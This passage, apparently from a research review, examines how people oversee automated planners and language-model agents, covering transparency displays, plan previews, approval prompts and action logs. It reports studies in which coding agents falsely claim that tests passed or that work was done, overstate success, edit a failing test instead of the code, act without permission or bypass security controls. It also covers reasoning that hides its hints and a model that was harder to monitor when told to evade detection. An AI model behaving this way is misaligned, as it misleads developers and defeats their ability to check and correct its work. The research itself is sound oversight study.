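NASA later built the same landing algorithm into a planner for ground staff who support several aircraft at once. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues had 12 airline pilots play this role under time pressure. Each pilot had to divert six aircraft in each of six scenarios. The three levels of explanation were similar to those in the earlier study.

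The researchers recorded what the pilots looked at as well as what they decided. Chen and colleagues similarly recommend separating how many sources an operator consults from whether the operator follows the planner's suggestion. An operator can read every weather report and then accept the recommendation, or reject it without checking anything.

Pilots with the basic display checked the weather or the landing charts for 62 to 65 per cent of recommendations. When the display also gave the estimated chance of success, with or without reasons, they did so for only 28 to 44 per cent. Adding the reasons made little difference. Ho and colleagues had suspected something similar because workload in their study was lowest when pilots saw the estimate without the reasons, though that difference was not statistically significant.

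The number also affected how often pilots looked for other airports. When it indicated low risk, they explored alternatives for about 38 per cent of aircraft, compared with 74 per cent with the basic display. When it indicated high risk, they did so about three-quarters of the time, as they did without it. The estimate therefore helped them spend their limited time on the aircraft that seemed to need it, which is useful as long as the planner's estimates are good.

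This study can't show what happens when the planner's recommendations are bad, because every recommendation was the best option its risk calculation could find. Pilots therefore lost nothing by checking less. If the planner had been using an out-of-date weather report, a pilot who opened the current one might have caught the problem, but pilots with more transparent displays opened it less often.

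Sadler and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of transparency on agreement with the planner, although their abstract says agreement increased. Pilots accepted between 73 and 95 per cent of recommendations on average, depending on the condition, and many accepted all of them, which left little room for an increase. Trust did rise significantly with transparency. But the study included no bad recommendations, so neither higher trust nor more agreement would show better judgement.

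### The cost in workload and time

Experiments give limited support to Miller's objection that busy operators do not have time to read transparent displays. Only two of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed found a higher workload. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, participants rated their physical effort higher, which the researchers attributed to the extra text they had to read. Other studies in the review found that workload did not change or fell.

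The effects on response time were more mixed. Greater transparency slowed responses in one experiment where people judged proposals, sped them up in two and made no difference in another. Tatasciore et al. and Gegoff et al. both found faster decisions and lower workload.

Participants in these vehicle-selection tasks decided faster with the more transparent display, even though it gave them more to look at, because it spared them some arithmetic. They could compare the planner's adjusted figures directly instead of finding the conditions on the map, working out which ones mattered and adjusting each score in their heads. This saves time and helps people accept a right plan with confidence, but it also encourages them to use the planner's figures without checking them, which could explain why they caught no more mistakes.

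A display that adds paragraphs of reasons but does none of the operator's work might have a different effect. The time limits were also fairly generous. Tatasciore and colleagues allowed 25 seconds for decisions that took about 11, and Gegoff and colleagues allowed a minute. Neither team varied the limit, so their results don't show what would happen if an operator had to reroute eight vehicles at once.

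The clearest report of a drawback comes from *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. In its experiment, 24 Army aviators did four cockpit-like tasks at once: responding to warning lights, tuning radios, tracking a moving target and managing fuel. Automation could take over any of these tasks when the software estimated that the aviator had too much to do.

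The transparent display had an extra panel with the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would take over or return a task. The aviators could also adjust some of the automation's decisions. The opaque display had only a switch for each task. In half the sessions the automation took over by itself, and in the other half it suggested a change and left the decision to the aviator.

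Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload without significantly increasing trust. They recommend opaque displays by default, with more information available on demand, and automation that takes over only with the aviator's approval. Letting aviators decide had clearer benefits than transparency, including better understanding of the situation and better-calibrated reliance.

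Vogl and colleagues' conclusion about transparency is hard to reconcile with some of their own averages. On a 100-point questionnaire, aviators rated their workload at about 61 with either display. Their pupils widened by 5 to 6 per cent with the transparent display and by 8 to 10 per cent with the opaque one, which would normally suggest that the transparent display took less effort. Vogl and colleagues also write that opaque displays helped aviators anticipate what would happen next, but average anticipation scores were 0.54 and 0.72 with the transparent display and 0.21 and 0.36 with the opaque one.

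The significant result for workload comes from a statistical combination of ten measures, so a few averages do not overturn it, but they make it too uncertain to justify hiding information by default. The experiment also gave the aviators no plans to accept or reject. The extra panel explained when the automation would take over a task, but showed little about how well it was then doing the task. An aviator trying to tune a radio may have had no use for that explanation.

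### What the larger reviews add

The benefits of transparency seem to depend on what the operator is doing. Van de Merwe and colleagues found benefits mainly in the six experiments where people responded to proposals and the five where they supervised a system and could intervene, with an exception in a nuclear control room. The evidence was unclear in the other six, where participants only watched, partly because there was little performance to measure.

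This distinction matters for delegation because an operator often moves between these roles. At the base, the operator judges a proposal when the planner recommends the patrol boat, then may mostly just watch during the boat's nine-minute trip. A display that helps the operator judge the proposal might not help them notice that the boat has gone off course.

Twelve of the 17 experiments tested people who were not experts in the task, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Because experts know what a sensible plan looks like, they might catch more errors, but they might also read less of the explanation. The airline-pilot studies are too small to settle this, and only the first included cases where following the planner would have been a mistake.

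A later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues covered both normal operation and automation failures. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, it found that transparency had a large positive effect on the accuracy of people and automation working together and a medium positive effect on their speed. Transparency also improved situation awareness and significantly increased people's dependence on the automation.

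The large gain in accuracy is good evidence that transparent displays are useful on average. But when a planner is usually right, people can become more accurate just by agreeing with it more, as they did with display B when 90 plans in 100 were right. Because dependence also increased, it is important to know how much of the gain came from people agreeing more. To find out, we would need separate counts from the original experiments of how many right and wrong plans people accepted.

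## Plan previews, action logs and approval prompts in language-model agents

In the experiments on transparent displays, a planner usually made one proposal and the operator accepted or rejected it. A language-model agent may take dozens of actions for a single request, and its plan can change as it works. Agents can show a plan before they start, log their actions as they run, request permission before risky actions, and provide a summary at the end.

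Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that can browse the web, run code and handle files, offers all four, but not every agent does. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* how Magentic-UI users can edit the plan, take over the browser, and approve or refuse actions the agent can't undo. Coding agents leave similar records. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that the agent writes the plan and the summary, while the surrounding software records the actions.

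### One coding task from plan to summary

In an invented example, a developer asks a coding agent to stop the planner at the base from using old wind forecasts.

The agent first proposes a plan to find the code that loads the forecast, make it reject any forecast more than an hour old, add a test for this, and run all the tests. The plan shows the developer how the agent has interpreted the request. The developer can then shorten the limit to 20 minutes or forbid changes to the fuel calculation, and these corrections are easy to make because the agent hasn't changed any files yet. But the agent hasn't opened the forecasts, so the plan can't include the fact that some use local time and others use UTC.

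While the agent works, the log lists the files it reads, the edits it makes and the commands it runs. It shows that an existing test failed and that the agent then changed the test instead of the code. The developer can stop the agent and have it restore the test, but only if they notice the edit among dozens of entries.

Next, the agent asks for permission to delete a folder of stored forecasts. The developer can allow or refuse the request, which shows the exact command but not that another program reads the same folder. A third option, such as moving the folder, would help. Several participants who tried Magentic-UI wanted to suggest an alternative instead of just accepting or rejecting the agent's action.

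According to the summary, the planner now rejects forecasts older than 20 minutes and all tests pass. Both statements are true, although the second depends on the altered test. The developer can still undo the edits but may not be able to recover the folder.

### Can people spot a bad plan?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review with 248 people recruited online. Each used a simulated assistant for six tasks, such as exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations behind the models of late 2026. About half the participants could edit the assistant's plans before it carried them out. About half, chosen independently of the first group, had to approve or correct each action.

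Three of the original plans were correct and three were flawed. Participants who couldn't edit the plans still read them and said whether they trusted each one to produce the right result. Averaged across the tasks, they trusted both the correct and the flawed plans about 87 per cent of the time, so their sensitivity, in signal detection terms, was close to zero.

This comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because a plan could be flawed and still work. The credit card plan produced the right result in more than 70 per cent of runs without editing, so it was reasonable to trust it. The currency plan, by contrast, failed in every run where participants could not edit it, yet 80 to 89 per cent of those participants trusted it. The user had asked for two exchanges, and the plan put both into one step. The software turned each main step into a single action, so one exchange never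 happened.

Letting people edit the currency plan helped only slightly. Only 10 to 13 per cent of participants who could edit it got the right result, although a tutorial had explained the rule about one action per step and the screen had a button for splitting a step in two. Many current agents would not have this flaw, so the exact figures may not apply to them. More generally, a plan can make sense to a reader even when the software will carry it out wrongly.

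Editing also made good plans worse. The researchers gave the three correct plans the top score of 5, but the average scores after editing ranged from 4.3 to 4.8. In an alarm-setting task, the assistant produced the right result in 89 to 95 per cent of runs with the original plan and in 75 to 82 per cent when participants could edit it. Across all six tasks, results were correct 54 per cent of the time when participants were not involved and 56 per cent when they could intervene at both stages, a difference that was not statistically significant. Involvement in planning also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

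### Choices that appear after planning

Some of the most important decisions come up only after the operator has approved the plan. In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. They could edit the plans and intervene while the agent worked. The table excludes attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors.

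| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In the aquarium task, the agent's most common error was estimating the youth price when it couldn't find it, which it did for six participants. Three of them noticed, but none worked out the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

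A plan that said "find the ticket prices" would not have revealed either assumption. The study had no condition without plan editing, so it can't show whether planning with the agent helped. It does show that people can approve a plan, keep all the usual controls and still get a wrong answer.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 coding-agent sessions recorded while developers worked on their own software. In 535 of them, the agent both wrote a structured task list and described its next steps in ordinary prose. The two matched poorly, with an average score of 0.275 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

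The task list usually came early and followed the wording of the developer's request. The prose plan tended to come later, after the agent had read the code, and covered only the next few steps. Both could be accurate, so the poor match between them doesn't mean the agent failed to do what it said it would. The match score is also approximate, because about a fifth of the prose steps that the researchers' software extracted were not in the text. But a developer who approves the first task list may be approving a plan the agent made before it understood the code. A second preview after the agent has read the code could be more useful than a more detailed first one.

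### Finding mistakes in a finished log

An operator who was doing something else while the agent worked has to reconstruct what happened. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study found the agent's record long and repetitive. The record mixed screenshots and individual actions with the agent's explanations, so it was only partly an action log.

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written explanation with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve participants judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct. They recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked explanation and 65 per cent with the checklist.

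Each display had its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. Participants' explanations suggest that the flowchart did badly because people often accepted a wrong answer when the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the price there.

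The third study combined the checklist with the full record. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it led to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary record and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the second row of the table follow from the published averages.

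| | Ordinary record | With linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer, from 1 to 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants identified wrong answers faster with the new display but did not identify more of them. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers. Tatasciore and colleagues found a similar pattern in their vehicle-selection experiment.

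The change in confidence may matter more. With the ordinary record, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident than people who accepted a right one, and that doubt might have led them to check again. People who saw the checklist were about equally confident whether the answer they accepted was right or wrong. There were only 11 wrong acceptances with each display, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

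The ticks may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers ticked every requirement the agent reported meeting, even when the report was wrong. A working product could show the same false ticks if it built its checklist from the agent's reports. Participants could also use a web browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Some said they would not make that much effort in everyday life.

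Evidence from professional developers is more limited. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarize two studies. In the first, by Catalan and colleagues, four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's output. In the second, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, who said they checked selected parts of an agent's work and relied on rules of thumb instead of reviewing everything. Four engineers are too few to show how common this loss of engagement is, and interviews can't show how many mistakes spot checks miss.

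### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving an agent's requests without reading them, because they come often and are nearly always harmless. None of these studies measured how often people approve requests in their own work, or whether they read them first. But the recorded coding sessions show that the habit could form easily.

In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, agents took 355,942 actions, of which 1,148 (about 0.3 per cent) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents or overwriting the history of a shared project. Sessions with at least one action averaged 65 actions. If an agent asked permission for every action, a developer would see about 65 requests in such a session, and about one request in 310 would involve an irreversible command.

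This resembles Parasuraman and Riley's account of alarms that people learn to ignore. A developer who approved everything unread would rarely have reason to regret it, and so would have little reason to start reading. If the agent asked only about commands that matched the pattern, it would make about one request every five sessions. The developer would have time to read each request carefully, and more reason to because requests would be rare.

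The argument for fewer requests depends on the software asking about the right actions. Deleting a temporary folder matches the pattern but may do no harm. A script that emails every customer might not match it, although nobody can unsend the emails. If the software classifies a dangerous action as routine, it never asks the operator. The corpus figures also don't show which actions the agents asked about.

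The closest experimental evidence comes from He and colleagues' trip-planning task. The plan was correct, but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the user's request. Among participants who couldn't edit the plan, having to approve each action helped significantly, but most results were still wrong. With approval, 23 per cent got the right result, compared with 6 per cent when the assistant worked by itself.

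The task needed only three actions, so fatigue is not an obvious explanation. But checking an itinerary against the task's many details, such as dates, places and a maximum hotel price, takes effort. A single well-timed approval request can fail if the operator has to do most of the checking from memory. Showing the user's conditions beside the proposed itinerary might help more than adding another confirmation button.

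Step-by-step approval did not improve results across the six tasks. Participants who couldn't edit plans got correct results 54 per cent of the time without it and 53 per cent with it. In the alarm and flight tasks, where the assistant was nearly always right, results were slightly worse with step-by-step approval, though not significantly. These findings are another reason to concentrate checks where the agent is likely to make mistakes or where a mistake would be hard to undo.

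Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study liked it when Magentic-UI asked for missing details, especially if it gathered several questions into one interruption. But the researchers expect that asking about every decision would burden users too much. In the aquarium example, the agent could reasonably choose which page to open first, but it should probably ask about a price rather than invent one.

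People often say they intend to check an agent's work. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 participants watched short videos and judged an AI system's answers to questions about them. They then said how they would use the system for a similar task. In 59 per cent of trials, they chose to use it and check its output independently. They chose this option about two-thirds of the time even when they gave the system one of the two highest trust ratings.

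This fits the distinction between trust and reliance, but people who say they intend to check may not do so. One participant in the first Magentic-UI study noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and trusted the result anyway.

### Delegation regret

Sometimes an operator is satisfied with the result but objects to an action the agent took to get it. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this delegation regret. Overriding a bad plan would not prevent it, because the output may be good even though the agent did something the operator didn't mean to authorize.

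In their study, 20 computer science undergraduates completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students worked in a controlled environment with made-up documents and a test email account. The table shows the average ratings they gave, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
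| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students mentioned that OpenClaw sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. The assignment check had higher stakes, but the agent only recommended a file, which the student could look at before acting. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want control over actions that are irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone are not enough to make them want it. They acknowledge that the tasks differed in other ways too, so the study can't isolate the cause.

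The email is also an imperfect example of good work done without permission. It received the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so some of the loss of trust may have come from its quality. And at least one student admitted telling the agent to send it, but still expected a final review because they might have wanted to change the content. So the disagreement may be about what an instruction means, since a person who says "write an email and send it" may be stating the goal while still expecting to see the draft.

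In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had written a file to the folder without being asked. One student complained that the agent hadn't mentioned it. The file did little harm, but the same behaviour could matter if the agent saved private information in a shared folder.

Some people other than computer science students also want to keep the final say. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of agents, from booking travel to managing their finances. In their written answers, participants often wanted the agent to do much of the work while a person stayed involved, supervised it or made the final decision. They were reacting to described scenarios, so their answers show what they say they want, not how they would respond to repeated requests for approval.

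### Showing what an agent may do and what it has changed

Pochampally and colleagues propose several displays to prevent delegation regret. One, an action-boundary display, appears when the agent moves from preparing something to committing to it. It would show the recipient and full draft of an email before the agent sent it, or the old and new versions of a file together. In the wind-forecast example, it could show the contents of the folder before the agent deleted it.

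They also suggest letting operators set permissions by type of action. An operator might let the agent search files freely, ask once before it writes to a new folder, and ask every time before it sends a message. This resembles Miller's suggestion that a subordinate could have different levels of authority within one mission. But if the settings become too complicated, operators may allow everything to get on with their work, which would remove the protection.

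A side-effect display would list files that the agent read, created or changed outside its immediate task. The operator wouldn't have to approve each one but could see that the agent had opened a financial document or left a new file behind. A long list would create the same problem as a long action log, so the display would need to separate expected changes from unexpected ones. The interface could also distinguish advice from action, so that operators don't mistake "here is a draft" for "I have sent this".

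The researchers sketched these ideas but did not test them. A useful test would include emails with mistakes and actions beyond the user's request, then count how many people noticed them. It should also run long enough for people to get used to the previews, because people who read them on the first day may be approving them unread after a month.

Permissions set by type of action may also help because people don't judge each task afresh. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants carried beliefs about an AI system's accuracy from one kind of task to another. Participants whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, even though its real accuracy changed between tasks. Pochampally and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that trust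 depends on the task instead of the agent.

The two findings are compatible. A student can assume that an agent good at finding files will also write good emails, yet still want to approve those emails before they go out. A permission rule would keep that check in place even when the agent's success at an easier task had made the student overconfident.

### The failures that users report

Laboratory tasks include only the failures that researchers create or happen to observe. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for other failures in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. They classified the posts with a language model and found 6,623 reports of agents handling delegated work in ways users did not expect, which they sorted into 23 categories. The following categories relate closely to plans, logs, approvals and summaries.

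| What users reported | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| The agent kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| It departed from the expected or approved plan | 11.5% |
| It claimed actions it had not taken | 10.3% |
| It did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| It took a consequential action without asking | 4.2% |
| It bypassed a safety or security control | 1.3% |
| It asked for permission unnecessarily | 1.2% |

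These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail. People are more likely to post about unusual or annoying experiences, and many of the posts came from coding communities. The classifier also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found, although most of the ones it reported were real.

Carefully reviewing a plan preview has little value if the agent then departs from the approved plan without telling the operator. An interface could compare each action with the approved step and alert the operator when the two no longer match. Miller similarly proposed that a subordinate should interrupt its supervisor when something significant departs from the plan. Minor changes are normal in coding, so the software would still have to determine which ones warrant an alert.

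Mittal and colleagues then showed short descriptions of these failures to 73 experienced users of agents. Participants generally expected the failures they considered more serious to be harder to notice. These included bypassing security controls, acting without asking and claiming work the agent hadn't done. They considered unnecessary requests for permission among the least serious.

These ratings don't show that agents should make more requests, because reading about one unnecessary request is different from dealing with dozens in a day. They also partly reflect familiarity, since people who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it. The ratings do point to a weakness in letting an agent decide when to ask. If it wrongly judges an action to be safe, the operator sees no request and can't refuse. For known risks, such as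 sending a message or deleting a shared folder, the surrounding software can require approval regardless of the agent's judgement.

For work that is hard to inspect, Mittal and colleagues suggest a dry run that previews the whole task, updates organized by the user's goals, and evidence such as screenshots or short video replays at the end. These would give operators something to check besides the agent's own account. But in the Magentic-UI studies, some participants accepted a wrong answer partly because the display included supporting evidence.

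Some users have developed their own checks. After an agent exceeded its task, one participant in the survey compared every changed file with the earlier version, discarded the changes and made the intended fix by hand. The participant now reviews the agent's changes before accepting them, instead of relying on its summary.

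## Whether an agent's own account matches what it did

An engineer can trace a wrong fuel gauge reading on a planner's display to a sensor or a formula, because a designer decided which part of the machine's state the gauge would show. A coding agent's closing report has no such fixed link to what the agent did. The language model that chose the agent's actions also wrote the plan and the report, and it could have written "all tests pass" whether or not the tests ran. Only the action log has an independent source, because the surrounding software keeps it.

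Lee and See argue that calibrated trust depends on information about what the automation does and how. Many people who use agents now get most of that information from the agent's own summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared such summaries with the logs of the 5,851 coding sessions in their September 2026 preprint. They started from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's 1987 argument that people use plans as a resource instead of following them step by step, and that much of the appearance of following a plan comes from how people describe their actions afterwards. Agents write down both the plan and the later description, so researchers can count the differences.

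### Measuring the gaps between plan, log and report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turned each record into a sequence of action types, such as read, write, execute (run a command) and network (fetch something from elsewhere). Suppose the developer in the wind-forecast example asks the agent for another small change, so that the planner fetches a new forecast when the stored one is old.

| Record | Content | Sequence |
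|---|---|---|
| Plan, $P$ | Read the forecast loader, change it, run the tests, fetch a live forecast | read, write, execute, network |
| Log, $L$ | Read the loader, read the settings, edit the loader, read a test, edit the test | read, read, write, read, write |
| Report, $R$ | "I updated the loader and ran the tests" | write, execute |

Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

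$$\text{Div}(P, L) = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(P, L)}{|P|}.$$

$|P|$ is the number of planned steps. LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order, even if other steps come between them. Here that series is "read, write", so divergence is $1 - 2/4 = 0.5$.

Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. If $m$ is the number of logged actions that do match a claim, then

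$$\text{Om}(L, R) = 1 - \frac{m}{|L|}.$$

Each claim can match only one action. The claim about the loader matches one of the five logged actions and the claim about the tests matches none, so omission is $1 - 1/5 = 0.8$. It would still be 0.8 if the agent had left out the false claim, because omission measures only how incomplete a report is, not whether its claims are true.

Repair measures whether the report looks more like the plan than like the log:

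$$C(R, X) = \frac{\text{LCS}(R, X)}{|R|}, \qquad \text{Rep} = C(R, P) - C(R, L).$$

Both reported steps appear in the plan in the right order, so $C(R, P) = 1$. Only the write appears in the log, so $C(R, L) = 0.5$, and repair is 0.5. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log. It doesn't show that the agent meant to mislead anyone.

### What the reports left out

On average, a report mentioned 9.4 per cent of the actions in its session. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model each report alone and asked it to list the actions the report implied. They scored the list against the log with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were right with the share of logged actions the list covered. The average F1 was 0.20 out of 1. In the forecast example, a reader would list one write and one execute. Half of that list is right and it covers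 a fifth of the log, so its F1 is 0.29.

These figures sound worse than they are, because reports are short and few developers would want one that listed every file the agent opened. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Even if all four claims were true and matched different actions, the report would leave out 93 per cent of the log, close to the study's median omission of 95 per cent.

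The study also overstates how much agents omit, because it treats only the agent's last message as the report but compares it with the log of the whole session. In the command-line sessions analysed in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), developers sent a median of five messages. An agent that had already described some of its work in an earlier reply would have no reason to describe it again, but the study would count that work as omitted.

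In the preprint's results, omission was 1.6 percentage points higher when developers later changed or removed the agent's code, after adjusting for session length and the number of actions and claims. This is statistically significant, although according to the abstract, omission did not depend on whether the session later needed human correction. The difference is too small for an operator to use to tell good sessions from bad ones.

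Agents abandoned 27.7 per cent of their planned steps on average. Departing from the plan did not predict whether developers later changed the agent's code, which suggests that it is an ordinary part of the work.

The median repair score was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. The score was positive in 38.7 per cent of the sessions that had all three records. But repair correlated with divergence at 0.55, so reports tended to lean towards the plan when the agent had departed further from it, which is when an operator most needs an accurate account.

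Some of this relationship comes from the definitions. If divergence is zero, every planned step appears in the log in the planned order. Any series of steps that the report shares with the plan must then also appear in the log, so repair cannot be above zero. The more the log departs from the plan, the more room there is for a positive score. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich adjusted for the lengths of the three records and found almost the same result, but this does not remove the built-in link. They could estimate the size of that link by repeating the calculation with reports swapped between sessions.

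Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to count false claims in agents' reports but failed to get a reliable figure. They used a language model to judge whether the log supported the claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, and a person checked 99 of its verdicts. The model accepted 66 of those claims, while the person accepted 36. Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was .185. They therefore draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3 per cent of claims lacked support. Their findings on omission are less affected, because a lenient judge would make reports look more complete than they are and so undercount omissions. Claude Code supplied 82.9 per cent of the sessions, so the results may not apply to other agents.

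The claims that the person rejected are more worrying than the averages. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files. Another reported creating a pull request (a set of changes submitted for others to review), but its log showed only that it had looked at the results of an automated check and read some files. A developer needs to know that the tests never ran, but can safely ignore dozens of unreported file reads.

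### How often developers catch a false report

Tang and colleagues used a language model to search 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes where the developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. In 22.6 per cent of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by saying that an upload, test or deployment had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that it hadn't.

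Like the Reddit percentages, this is a share of complaints, not of all reports. It also leaves out every false report that the developer believed, because a developer who thinks the tests passed won't complain.

The share of episodes involving misreporting grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of episodes fell. The growth was not significant within code editors or command-line tools alone, so part of it may reflect a shift towards command-line tools, where misreporting made up a larger share of episodes. More than a quarter of the sessions come from the same collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

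*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower figure. It compared the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests with the code and flagged 1.7 per cent as highly inconsistent. The researchers also sorted 432 mismatched descriptions by hand. The most common problem, found in 45.4 per cent of them, was that the description claimed changes the agent had not made.

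However, their software checked only for rough signs of a mismatch, such as a description that mentions tests when no test file has changed. It missed nearly half of the clearly misaligned descriptions in a hand-checked sample. It also couldn't detect a false claim that the tests had passed, because the changed code doesn't record whether anyone ran them.

Inaccurate reports mostly overstate success. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 235 of the unfaithful claims (69.3 per cent) were of this kind. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine were reports of completion. None of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion conflicted with the records. These numbers are small, but they suggest that developers have more reason to check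 a report of success than a report of failure.

### Whether the agent's reasoning shows why it acted

A developer who doubts a report might read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote before acting. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to questions and, when a hint changed the model's answer, checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. In most of those cases it did not. This is the same kind of test as telling the convoy's agent that the bridge is open.

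Monitorability is a less demanding property. Reasoning is monitorable if a person or program that reads it can detect misbehaviour, even if the reasoning is not a full account of how the model reached its decision. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) cites work by Guan and colleagues from the same year showing that a monitor's judgements depend on which parts of a run it can see.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

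The finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions, so the finding is not evidence that Astra routinely hides what it is doing. But when a monitor finds nothing suspicious in Astra's reasoning, that is now weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. The finding is more credible because OpenAI had a commercial interest in reporting the opposite. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

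Most developers in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions couldn't have relied on the agent's reasoning, because only 11.5 per cent of the sessions contained separate reasoning entries. Half of those entries were 40 characters or shorter, so they were probably summaries.

### Linking each claim to the action behind it

Since the log does not depend on what the agent writes, designers have tried to connect the agent's report to it. Kim and colleagues built LEDGER, which runs alongside a coding agent and turns the session into a graph. A developer can start from a claim in the report, follow a link to the test or file that supports it, and open the original log entry.

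In one of their examples, an agent added a route-finding function to a software library and ran tests, which passed. It then noticed that the function did not handle missing points properly, fixed the problem and ran another test. In its final report, the agent mentioned one passing run. The graph showed that the earlier tests covered the main function and the later one covered the fix, so a developer could see what each result supported.

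In LEDGER, ordinary software copies the log entries, but a language model decides how to group them and which entry supports which claim. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these links can be incomplete or wrong, and they keep the original entries visible so people can check them. They demonstrated LEDGER on two sessions and did not test whether it helps people find errors.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tested evidence links for agents that search the web. The system picks out the pages an answer depends on, reopens them with the agent's searches and filters in place, and highlights the relevant text. Fourteen participants each checked eight answers, half of which were wrong, and submitted what they thought was the right answer. They used HANSEL for four answers and an ordinary interface with source links for the other four. The step-by-step log was available throughout. The counts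 in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers submitted | 42 of 56 (75%) | 46 of 56 (82%) |
| Right answers submitted when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Average time to a right answer | 168 s | 130 s |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

Participants were significantly faster and more confident with HANSEL, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. When the agent was wrong, they still failed to find the right answer in about a third of cases. With the linked checklist that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, people also found errors faster but did not find more of them. Both studies were small and used web tasks, so they don't establish whether links would help developers check a coding agent's report.

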